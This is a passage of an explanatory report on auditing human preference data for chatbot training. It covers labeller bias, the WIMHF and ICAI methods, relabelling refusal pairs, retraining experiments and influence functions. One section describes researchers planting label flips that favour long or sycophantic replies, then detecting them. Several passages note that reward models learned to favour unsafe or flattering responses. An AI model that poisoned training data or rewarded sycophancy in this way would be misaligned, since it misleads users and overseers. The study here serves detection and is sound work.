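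Labellers don't have to be malicious for this to happen. Suppose three people compare chatbot responses and each picks the longer one 90% of the time, whatever its quality. If the longer response is better in half of the pairs, each person is right only 50% of the time. Any two of them agree on 82% of the pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). The agreement formula is then (2*a* − 1)² = 0.64, which gives an estimated accuracy of 90% for each person, but the 90% is actually how often they pick the longer response.

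A careful labeller who joins this group and picks the better response 90% of the time would agree with each of the others on half of the pairs. The formula would therefore estimate this labeller's accuracy at 50%, the same as for someone who clicks at random, and the method would give no weight to the only good labeller in the group.

Recording labellers' group membership helps only if the groups' preferences differ. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a model, related to Dawid-Skene, that divides each labeller's bias into a part shared with a group and an individual part. The model could detect that younger labellers favour long responses more than older ones do, but comparing the groups would not reveal a preference they share equally.

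Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, consider what a developer should do when checks may share the bias of the original label. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the response a labeller chose is better, and two other judges both approve the choice. The developer assumes that judges approve 90% of correct choices and 30% of wrong ones. Each approval then triples the odds, and the probability rises from 60% to 93%. But if the chosen response is also the longer one, the judges may approve it 90% of the time even when it is worse. Their approvals would then leave the probability at 60%.

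Yang and colleagues prove that when judgements share a lasting bias, methods that treat them as independent can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label. A fresh label can help more than another check, as long as the person giving it is more likely to agree with the original label when it is right than when it is wrong. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, their method reduced the expected cost of errors and checks by an average of 4.65%, compared with one that tracked the label's correctness and the bias separately. To use the method, a developer would need another way to measure how strongly the bias affects judgements, such as questions with known answers.

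Matters of taste may have no right answer to estimate. Dawid-Skene treats disagreement as error, so it gives less weight to a labeller whose judgements consistently differ from everyone else's. An auditor who wants to know what labellers like, rather than who is accurate, has to look at the content of the responses.

### From choices to descriptions in words

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, a method for finding labellers' preferences without first guessing what they might be. It needs only pairs of responses and a record of which one labellers preferred.

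The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, then subtracts one response's list from the other's. If both responses are about a landlord who kept a deposit, much of what they have in common cancels out. The remainder reflects their differences, for example that one is a list of steps and the other asks which country the user lives in.

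A sparse autoencoder then converts these differences into a small set of features, which people can often describe in words. This network learns to reconstruct the differences from only a few active features. Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset, with 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of that feature and negative if the second does.

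A language model described each feature by writing down what distinguished the responses in five pairs where the feature had high values. Another model then judged which response better fit the description in 300 other pairs. The researchers kept a feature only if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. When the researchers replaced the sparse autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, only about 5 passed.

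Finally, a regression estimates how each feature is related to the labellers' choices:

*P*(A wins) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here σ is the function used in the Bradley-Terry formula, and β shows the direction and strength of the preference. The regression includes a length term because responses with features such as headings and lists also tend to be longer. Without this term, any preference for long responses would appear as a preference for headings.

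Movva and colleagues tested how much the features capture by using them to predict which response won. The features' average AUC over five datasets was 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A reward model trained on the same kind of data averaged 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, the features did almost as well as the reward model (0.700 against 0.716). On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, they did much worse (0.587 against 0.789), so a list of features for that dataset leaves out most of what a reward model can learn from it.

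There is some evidence that the features match what labellers had in mind. In the Community Alignment dataset, labellers explained some of their choices. At least one of a pair's four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

### Conflicting preferences

The table lists some of the preferences WIMHF found. Each figure is the change in a response's predicted win rate, in percentage points, with length held constant. PRISM contains conversations with labellers from many backgrounds about values and controversial topics, and the Reddit data come from votes on comments.

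| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | States firm opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
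| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Developers often combine several such datasets for preference training. A developer who combines LMArena with HH-RLHF will reward a model for complying with harmful requests in some examples and for refusing them in others. Jokes and informal language also made a response more likely to be preferred on LMArena and Reddit, but less likely in PRISM.

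These conflicts don't show that the datasets' labellers have different values, because the prompts, responses and instructions also differed. Someone whose own request was just refused also has a reason to vote against the refusal that a paid labeller doesn't have. Showing a labeller effect would require different people to judge the same pairs under the same instructions.

The figures are also correlations, as Movva and colleagues point out. For example, the −34 for sustainability probably reflects labellers rejecting irrelevant answers rather than not caring about the environment. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, and 75% of the labellers described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability even where it is relevant, because it learns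 from the labellers' choices and not their reasons.

Community Alignment also identifies each labeller by a code, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each preference varied between people. Labellers differed most over whether responses should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A chatbot trained on everyone's choices together will keep writing lists, even for that 18%.

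The preference for lists or paragraphs also varied with age, gender and education, and reactions to sustainability varied with country and politics. But the published table gives p-values, not the size or direction of these differences. As with the POPQUORN results, the regressions had no terms for individual labellers, so some of the p-values may be too low.

### What labellers had the chance to choose

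Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if the two responses differ in the relevant way, and expressed if labellers' choices then favour one side. For example, a labeller who likes the word "delve" cannot show it by choosing between two responses if both contain the word or neither does.

In most preference datasets, models write the responses, so models largely determine which preferences people can express. PRISM and Community Alignment gave labellers the same instructions for starting conversations, but produced the responses differently. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model, instructed to reflect diverse values, wrote four responses to each prompt. These were similar in style but differed in content, for example in whether they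 recommended famous sights or little-known places. If labellers show no preference about tone in Community Alignment, it could be because they hardly ever had a choice of tone.

This limit tightens as a model's style becomes more uniform. If a model writes formally 73% of the time, two of its replies will differ in formality in about 39% of pairs (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). If it writes formally 98% of the time, they will differ in about 4%. In 10,000 comparisons, people who dislike formal replies would have about 3,900 chances to vote against one in the first case and about 400 in the second. Most of their dislike would then go unrecorded, and the developer could wrongly conclude that they were satisfied.

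The first two stages of WIMHF don't use labellers' choices, so a developer can check which preferences are measurable before paying for any labels. If the candidate responses never differ in formality, for example, the developer can have a model rewrite some of them or add responses written by people. Labellers could then choose between more and less formal responses, though they might not notice the difference.

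### Compressing preferences into written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to put preferences into words. In constitutional AI, a model judges responses by following a list of written principles called a constitution. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) starts with the judgements and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

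In Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), a language model reads pairs of responses along with the labellers' choices, and suggests principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". ICAI groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then uses each remaining principle to choose a response from each pair, or marks the principle as irrelevant to that pair. ICAI discards principles that disagree with the labellers more often than they agree, or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the most useful of the rest.

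Findeis and colleagues tested the result by giving a constitution to a language model and checking whether it made the same choices as the labellers on new pairs. This is a weak test for ordinary preferences, because GPT-4o agreed with the labellers about as well without a constitution. The researchers therefore also reversed all the labels, so that the worse response counted as the winner. GPT-4o then matched 27% of the choices without a constitution and 66% with one based on only 65 pairs. This shows that the method can recover preferences that the model does not already have.

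ICAI also found that some preferences varied between datasets. Responses with numbered lists won about 73% of the relevant comparisons in AlpacaEval, 72% in PRISM and 62% in LMArena. Responses that put neutrality before information won 58% in PRISM but 41% in LMArena. But ICAI tests each principle separately, without holding length constant, so some of the apparent preference for lists could be a preference for longer responses.

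ICAI's explanations of group differences are less convincing. People born in one region had ranked Mistral 7B unusually highly in PRISM, and ICAI suggested that they liked concise responses. But Findeis and colleagues generated the constitution from only 30 pairs, all of which Mistral had won, and tested it on the same pairs. Any principle that described Mistral's usual style would have predicted those choices, whether or not it was the reason for them. The researchers warn that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well, and that someone could pick the one that supports a prejudice.

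Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking ten features from each on five datasets. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted labellers' choices, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50. ICAI's top ten for LMArena did not include the preferences for Markdown and for unsafe responses. This is partly because the list was short, since Findeis and colleagues did find a preference for numbered lists on LMArena when they tested 400 candidate principles. ICAI's principles tend to be broad, such as answering directly, while WIMHF's features are more specific. When Movva and colleagues put both sets of features into one regression, each still had significant features that the other did not cover, so an auditor can learn from using both. ICAI is easier to try on a small dataset.

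### Correcting a dataset after an audit

An audit can help developers find examples they may want to change. Movva and colleagues looked at LMArena pairs in which one response refused a request and the other complied. Many of the requests were toxic, and people overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. The researchers took the 1,000 pairs with the highest values for this feature, swapped the winner and loser in each, and trained a reward model on the corrected data.

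RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model gives the best response the highest score. Correcting the labels raised accuracy on the safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. The original score was so far below chance that the reward model must have learned to favour unsafe responses. Because only the labels changed, the improvement is strong evidence that the relabelled votes were responsible. But the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and it was not used to train a chatbot.

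The same correction changed LMArena's rankings, which developers use to compare chatbots. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Some of the apparent quality gap between models came from how often they refused requests.

A developer that swaps the labels is replacing the voters' preferences with its own policy, since the voters probably did prefer the responses they chose. This is easy to defend when the request is for help with violence, but harder when a feature also covers needless refusals of harmless requests. Because a short description never captures a feature exactly, a person should read a sample of the affected pairs before the developer changes them.

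A gentler option is to delete the pairs, so that the model learns nothing from them instead of learning the opposite. If an unwanted pattern comes from the choice of responses, as it seems to with sustainability, adding new pairs may work better than changing the labels. The developer could add prompts where sustainability matters and see whether people then prefer responses that mention it.

Some preferences don't need the same correction for everyone, because people differ. Movva and colleagues let the weight on paragraphs or lists vary between labellers while keeping the other weights the same. After 16 conversations with a person, this improved the prediction of that person's later choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but the method allows a chatbot to adapt its layout to a user without also adapting its politics.

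A developer that corrects votes should keep the originals next to the corrected ones, with the reason for each change. It also has to audit the corrected data again, because removing one preference can strengthen another. In one case, a penalty on length made a chatbot sound more confident.

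## Testing whether labellers changed the model

An audit of preference data can show that labellers favoured formal replies, but a chatbot trained on the data might have written formally anyway because of its base model or its demonstrations. To show a labeller effect, a developer has to find out whether the model would behave differently if other people had labelled the same items. For formality, the effect is a difference between two averages:

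effect = average formal share of models trained on group A's labels − average formal share of models trained on group B's labels

The averages cover many possible training runs and samples of people from each group. Everything else has to stay the same, including the base model, the prompts and the candidate replies. Christian and colleagues found that the base model affects a reward model's values, and Bharadwaj and colleagues changed what reward models favoured just by adding training pairs.

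A developer who has trained one model sees only one of the two outcomes and has to estimate the other. The table lists the ways to do this, from strongest evidence to weakest.

| Method | How it estimates the other outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with different labellers | Another group labels the same items, and the developer trains a second model | Expensive, and the groups may differ in several ways at once |
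| Removing or reweighting a group | The developer retrains without the group's labels, or counts them less | The group may have labelled different items from everyone else |
| Influence functions | A formula estimates how the model would change if one label counted less | The formula is approximate, especially for large groups of labels |
| Outside comparison | An auditor compares a post-trained model with its base model or with another model | Many other things changed too |

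Deng and colleagues, among others, provide evidence that models can learn individual labellers' habits. This evidence doesn't show whether the labellers changed the model, because nobody replaced the labellers to see whether the model would differ.

### Retraining with labels from different groups

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) provide a good template for such an experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity*, although they varied the labelling tool and not the people. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a tool for marking hate speech and offensive language. Each group labelled the same 3,000 tweets, with three labels per tweet. The share of "hate speech" labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the five versions.

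They then trained BERT ten times on each version's labels, using different random seeds. For offensive language, four of the versions produced models whose predictions agreed closely (0.86 to 0.90 after correction for chance). The fifth version, which put all the questions on one screen, produced models that agreed less with the others (0.68 to 0.75), so a difference in how people gave the labels had affected the models' predictions.

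Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the people caused this result. But a developer can't randomly assign whether a labeller went to school in Nairobi. Retraining one copy of the model on labels from Kenyans and another on labels from Americans would measure the effect of hiring one group instead of the other, including all their differences in age, schooling and experience.

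Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published test with real groups, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness (whether a reply recognises the user's feelings) and other qualities. They then used DPO to train seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' replies. The table shows the average differences, on scales from 0 to 1.

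| Models trained on ratings from | Compared with | Quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White people | Black people | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant but modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement mattered more than gender. When they replaced the individual ratings with majority votes, the reduction shrank to 0.158, although this also left fewer training examples.

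The experiment is weaker evidence for a labeller effect than the p-values suggest, because the groups did not rate the same replies. Each person rated five replies drawn at random from 1,761. The 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings, and 690 ratings from White participants would cover only about a third of the replies the Black participants rated. Some of the difference between the models could therefore come from the replies rather than the labellers.

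In each comparison, all seven models learned from the same two sets of ratings, so they are not independent tests either. A chance quirk in one set would affect every model. The p-values indicate whether the result would hold for other models, not whether it would hold for another 138 people. Ali and colleagues could have checked this by splitting one group in half at random and training a model on each half. If those two models differed by 0.04, a difference of 0.046 between groups would be weak evidence that the choice of group mattered.

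The direction of the results is also hard to explain. Conservatives and Black participants tended to give replies higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals and White participants did, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Rating every reply generously should not lower a model's score, since DPO trains on which of two replies was rated higher. The groups may have ranked the replies differently or happened to see different ones.

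Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, kept the items identical by simulating the labellers. They trained two copies of a base model on the same 500 survey questions and the same candidate answers. For one copy, 90% of the labellers were Democrats and 10% Republicans, and for the other the shares were reversed. Each labeller preferred the candidate answer that was most popular with their party in real surveys.

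The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ. Over five runs, the two copies of Mistral chose different answers an average of 12% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS and 41% for Qwen. In every run, the copy with mostly Democratic labellers gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

Törnberg and colleagues did not train pairs of copies on the same mix of labellers, so chance in training may account for some of the 12 to 41%. A side experiment with a smaller Qwen model gives a rough idea of how much. Two copies differed on 3.8% of the questions when both learned from simulated labellers drawn from the whole population, and on 31.9% when each had its own partisan labellers. But the researchers ran each condition only once.

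The main results probably overstate the effect real labellers would have. Real Democrats often disagree with their party's most popular answer, but the simulated ones never did. The researchers also used intensive training to make any effect visible. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3 to 4% of the questions. The experiment shows that a strong difference between groups can pass into a model, but not how large the effect is in commercial chatbots.

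Differences in the amount of data can look like differences in judgement. For *Whose Preferences?* (2024), Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues had 1,000 people judge whether a moderator should treat two similar comments alike when they mention different groups, such as men and women. They added these labels to an older dataset and trained classifiers on labels from different groups, with 20 random seeds for each. On a mixed test set, classifiers trained on White people's labels averaged 64.2%, compared with 58.3% for non-White people's labels. (The score is the average of the accuracies on the two possible answers.)

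The classifiers did not usually predict their own group's labels best. Al Kuwatly and colleagues had found the same for personal attacks. In the older dataset, people labelled as many comments as they liked, so the groups labelled different comments and different numbers of them. A classifier trained on fewer labels may do worse even if the groups agree perfectly.

Before retraining a model, a developer can do a check that takes less computation. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) simulates a model that always gives one group's combined label, and measures its errors against another group's labels. If the two groups' labels differ no more than the labels from two random halves of one group, retraining will probably not reveal a difference either.

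### Removing or reweighting one group's labels

A developer that can't afford new labels can retrain on the old ones with one group's labels removed. Suppose one group made 100 of 1,000 comparisons and chose the formal reply in 75 of them, while the other labellers chose it in 450 of their 900. The formal reply's overall share is 52.5%, which at β = 0.1 produces a model that writes formally 73% of the time. Without the group, the share is 50% and the model stays neutral.

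Removing any 100 labels also makes the dataset smaller, so the developer should train a control model after removing 100 labels at random. On average, this leaves the share of formal choices at 52.5%. Where possible, the developer should pick the random labels from the same items that the group labelled. If only that group had seen the prompts about law, for example, removing its labels would also remove law from the training data.

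Changing the weight of the group's labels gradually gives more information. If they count half, formal replies win 51.3% of the weighted comparisons and the model writes formally 63% of the time. If formality falls steadily as the weight falls, that is better evidence of the labels' effect than a single comparison between models, because chance is less likely to produce a steady fall.

Tests of reweighting also need a control. Agis Lerner and colleagues trained a classifier on each group's labels and had the classifiers vote, which gave every group the same weight however many labels it had supplied. Compared with a single classifier trained on everyone's labels, the vote raised accuracy from 62.2% to 66.1% on women's labels and from 60.2% to 64.3% on men's. But combining several classifiers often improves accuracy whatever their training data, and the similar gains for men and women suggest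 that this happened here. Repeating the vote with classifiers trained on randomly formed groups, like the control groups that Orlikowski and colleagues used, would show how much of the gain came from using the real groups.

The choice of test examples can also exaggerate an effect. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) defines a country's distinctive preferences as the choices that disagree with a global reward model, but warns that this definition is a convenience for measurement and does not capture authentic cultural values. Such a test set will contain labellers' ordinary mistakes, because these also disagree with the global model.

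### Estimating the effect of a single label

Retraining once for every label would be impossibly expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from a model that the developer has already trained. Let *ℓᵢ* be the loss on label *i*, and let *f* be the behaviour of interest, such as the reward gap between formal and casual replies. At the end of training, the parameters minimise the average loss, so its slope is zero. Giving label *i* a little extra weight ε adds a slope of ε∇*ℓᵢ*, and the parameters must shift until the other labels cancel it:

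change in parameters = −ε *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓᵢ*

*H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how strongly the data hold the parameters in place. Multiplying by the slope of *f* gives the effect on the behaviour:

influence of label *i* on *f* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓᵢ*

Removing one of *n* labels lowers its weight by 1/*n*, so *f* changes by about −influence/*n*. To estimate the effect of removing all of one person's or group's labels, the developer adds up these changes.

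The earlier example of 1,000 comparisons shows how accurate the formula is. Suppose the reward model has a single parameter, the gap between its scores for formal and casual replies. The formula predicts that removing a formal choice lowers the gap by 1/525 and removing a casual choice raises it by 1/475. For the group with 75 formal and 25 casual choices, the predicted change is −0.090. Retraining without the group would change the gap by −0.100. The prediction is about a tenth too small because the formula assumes a tiny change to the data, and this group makes up a tenth of it.

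For a real reward model, the Hessian is far too large to calculate. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained a reward model based on Llama 3 with 42 million adjustable parameters, so its Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries. They used an approximation called DataInf, which writes *v* for the slope of the loss on one label and λ for a small positive constant:

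*H*⁻¹ ≈ the average over all labels of (1/λ) × [*I* − *vv*ᵀ / (λ + *v*ᵀ*v*)]

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The approximation inverts a simple matrix for each label and then averages the results, instead of averaging the enormous matrices first and inverting that average, as the exact method would. Min and colleagues also compressed each slope from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf alone.

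Researchers tested the method by planting biases in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. They reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer replies in one version, and 4.2% to favour sycophantic replies in another. They measured each label's influence on the reward model's errors on a separate set of trusted comparisons, in which the better reply was also short or free of flattery. Ranking labels by influence separated the planted ones from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. Other ways of scoring the labels reached an AUC of about 0.6.

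The method also found problems in the original labels. People checked the 100 labels that the length test ranked as most harmful and considered 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. In a random sample of 100, they considered 13 wrong. So the ranking is a good way to choose labels for review, but deleting all the flagged labels would remove many correct ones.

The results depend heavily on the trusted comparisons. As few as 50 were enough for good results, but the AUC for length fell to 0.62 when the trusted comparisons came from a different dataset. The auditor's taste can also affect them, because an auditor who dislikes long replies will choose trusted comparisons that make labels favouring length look harmful.

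Influence functions usually estimate how a model would change if a label were removed, not if someone else had given it. An auditor could calculate the effect of reversing a label, but would need other people to label the same examples to know which labels they would have reversed. Min and colleagues measured effects on a reward model, so a developer would still have to train a chatbot to see whether its writing changed.

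### Comparisons from outside

An auditor without the training data can give the same prompts to a base model and its post-trained version. If the answers differ, post-training changed the model, but the cause could be supervised fine-tuning, the reward model or the developer's instructions. Chooi compared two Llama models to try to narrow down the cause, and recommends a larger experiment in which identical base models receive the same supervised fine-tuning and different English-speaking communities then help train them.

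Outsiders can also compare a model's opinions with those of different groups. Yang (2025) did this for reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives* and found that they matched several demographic groups poorly. But a match with a group's opinions doesn't show that the group labelled the model's data. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that reward models trained on data about truthfulness still tended to favour left-leaning statements. The models preferred left-leaning positions on climate and labour unions but right-leaning ones on tax. The researchers checked the truthfulness data for political content and stylistic cues, and tried to rule out both as explanations.

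Outsiders can use public preference data to attempt some retraining. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how its team collected the Community Alignment dataset in five countries, partly with prompts chosen in advance. An auditor could train a separate copy of one open model on the labellers' choices from each country. But labellers in France, Italy and Brazil were native speakers of French, Italian and Portuguese, so the copies might differ because of language as well as taste.

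### An audit of a preference for formality

Suppose a developer suspects that its Nigerian labellers have made its chatbot more formal. It may have formed this suspicion by applying a method such as WIMHF to old preference data, so it needs new comparisons to test it. Before collecting them, the developer writes down its hypothesis that labellers recruited in Nigeria will choose formal replies more often than labellers recruited in the United States, and that models trained on the Nigerian labellers' choices will write more formally.

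A model writes several thousand replies and rewrites each one in the other style. People check that the two versions have the same content and similar length. Both pools of labellers judge the same pairs in random order, with the same instructions, time limits and tool, which shows no AI suggestions. The developer matches the pools for age and education as far as it can. In a third arm of the experiment, several chatbots judge the same pairs.

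The number of labellers depends on the smallest preference worth detecting. To distinguish 52.5% from 50%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real preference (80% power), one pool needs this many independent comparisons:

*n* = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.525 × 0.475)]² / 0.025² ≈ 3,100

Comparisons from the same person are not independent. If each person gives *m* comparisons and the intraclass correlation is 0.1, the developer has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.1.

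| Comparisons per person | Comparisons needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| 5 | 4,400 | 880 |
| 20 | 9,100 | 455 |
| 100 | 34,200 | 340 |

Raising the number of comparisons per person from 20 to 100 nearly quadruples the total number of comparisons but reduces the number of people needed by only about 115. The audit needs at least 310 people, however many comparisons each person makes. It also needs many different pairs of replies. Juzek and Ward used only 30 pairs, which left their estimate of the preference for words that chatbots overuse very uncertain.

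These figures are for testing one pool against an even split. To compare two pools, the developer has to estimate two percentages, each with its own margin of error. If one pool prefers formal replies 52.5% of the time and the other 50%, the developer needs about 6,300 independent comparisons from each pool. If each person makes 20 comparisons, the developer needs about 18,200 from each pool, which takes 910 people per pool.

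### What AI use does to the audit

Labellers who secretly ask a chatbot for the answer can hide a difference between the pools or create a false one. The table assumes that chatbots choose the formal reply 60% of the time and supply 30% of the labels in the affected pools. The last two columns show how often a model trained on each pool's choices would write formally at β = 0.1.

| Who uses AI | Nigerian pool's formal choices | US pool's formal choices | Model from Nigerian pool | Model from US pool |
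|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 52.5% | 50.0% | 73% | 50% |
| Both pools | 54.8% | 53.0% | 87% | 77% |
| Only the Nigerian pool | 54.8% | 50.0% | 87% | 50% |
| Only the US pool | 52.5% | 53.0% | 73% | 77% |

If both pools use AI, the difference in their choices shrinks from 2.5 to 1.75 points, and the developer needs about twice as many comparisons to detect it. Törnberg and colleagues found a similar effect when they mixed shared feedback into the data for their two partisan models. As shared feedback rose from none to half of the data, the proportion of questions on which the models differed fell from 31.9% to 16.9%. If only the US pool uses AI, the developer would wrongly find that Americans prefer formality slightly more than the other pool does, when they actually prefer it less.

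The AI-labelled arm helps the developer estimate how much this has happened. In a pilot, the developer looks for pairs on which chatbots and people disagree strongly for reasons unrelated to formality. It then has a few people from each pool judge these pairs under supervision, without access to AI. The share of AI labels in the whole pool is roughly:

AI share = (pool's rate − supervised people's rate) / (chatbots' rate − supervised people's rate)

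Suppose chatbots choose a certain kind of reply 95% of the time, supervised people choose it 40% of the time, and the whole pool chooses it 56.5% of the time. The estimated AI share is then (56.5 − 40)/(95 − 40), or 30%. The developer can use this share to remove the chatbots' contribution from the Nigerian pool's preference for formality. If the pool prefers the formal reply 54.75% of the time and chatbots prefer it 60% of the time, the estimated rate for the human labellers is (54.75 − 0.3 × 60)/0.7, or 52.5%.

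The accuracy of this correction depends on how well the developer guessed which chatbots the labellers used. The AI share and the supervised rate also have margins of error, which make the corrected figure less certain. The estimate applies to the pool as a whole and doesn't show which labellers used AI.

### Training the models and deciding

The developer randomly divides each pool into ten teams of 91 people and trains one model on each team's choices, using the same base model and settings. Models from the same pool can then differ both because of chance in training and because different people happened to join each team. Ten models trained on one combined set of labels would differ only because of chance in training.

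Training also amplifies chance differences between the teams. Each team's share of formal choices, estimated from 1,820 comparisons, has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. At β = 0.1, a team with no real preference could easily produce a model that writes formally between 31% and 69% of the time. Averaging ten models per pool restores the test's power to just under 80%, but that is about the same as comparing the labels directly, so retraining can't make up for having too few labellers in an audit.

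The developer tests all 20 models on several hundred new prompts about subjects that did not appear in training. Contractions are easy to count, and a mixed group of people can rate formality without knowing which model wrote each reply. Using a single chatbot for the ratings is risky because it may have the same preference that the audit is meant to detect. The developer also repeats the experiment with a second base model, in case the first responds unusually to this kind of training.

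A decision rule written before training prevents the developer from choosing whichever result it likes. In the table, "clear" means the 95% confidence interval for the difference, after correction for AI use, excludes zero.

| Difference in labels | Difference in models | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear, in the same direction | The choice of labellers changed the model |
| Clear | Not clear | The pools differ, but the audit has not shown an effect on the model |
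| Not clear | Clear | Look for a fault in the training or a chance result, and repeat the audit |
| Not clear | Not clear | Inconclusive, unless the margins of error are small |

If the models from both pools wrote formally half the time on average, this audit's 95% confidence interval would allow for a real difference of up to about 17 percentage points in either direction. To rule out a difference of more than 5 points, the developer would need about 12 times as many labellers.
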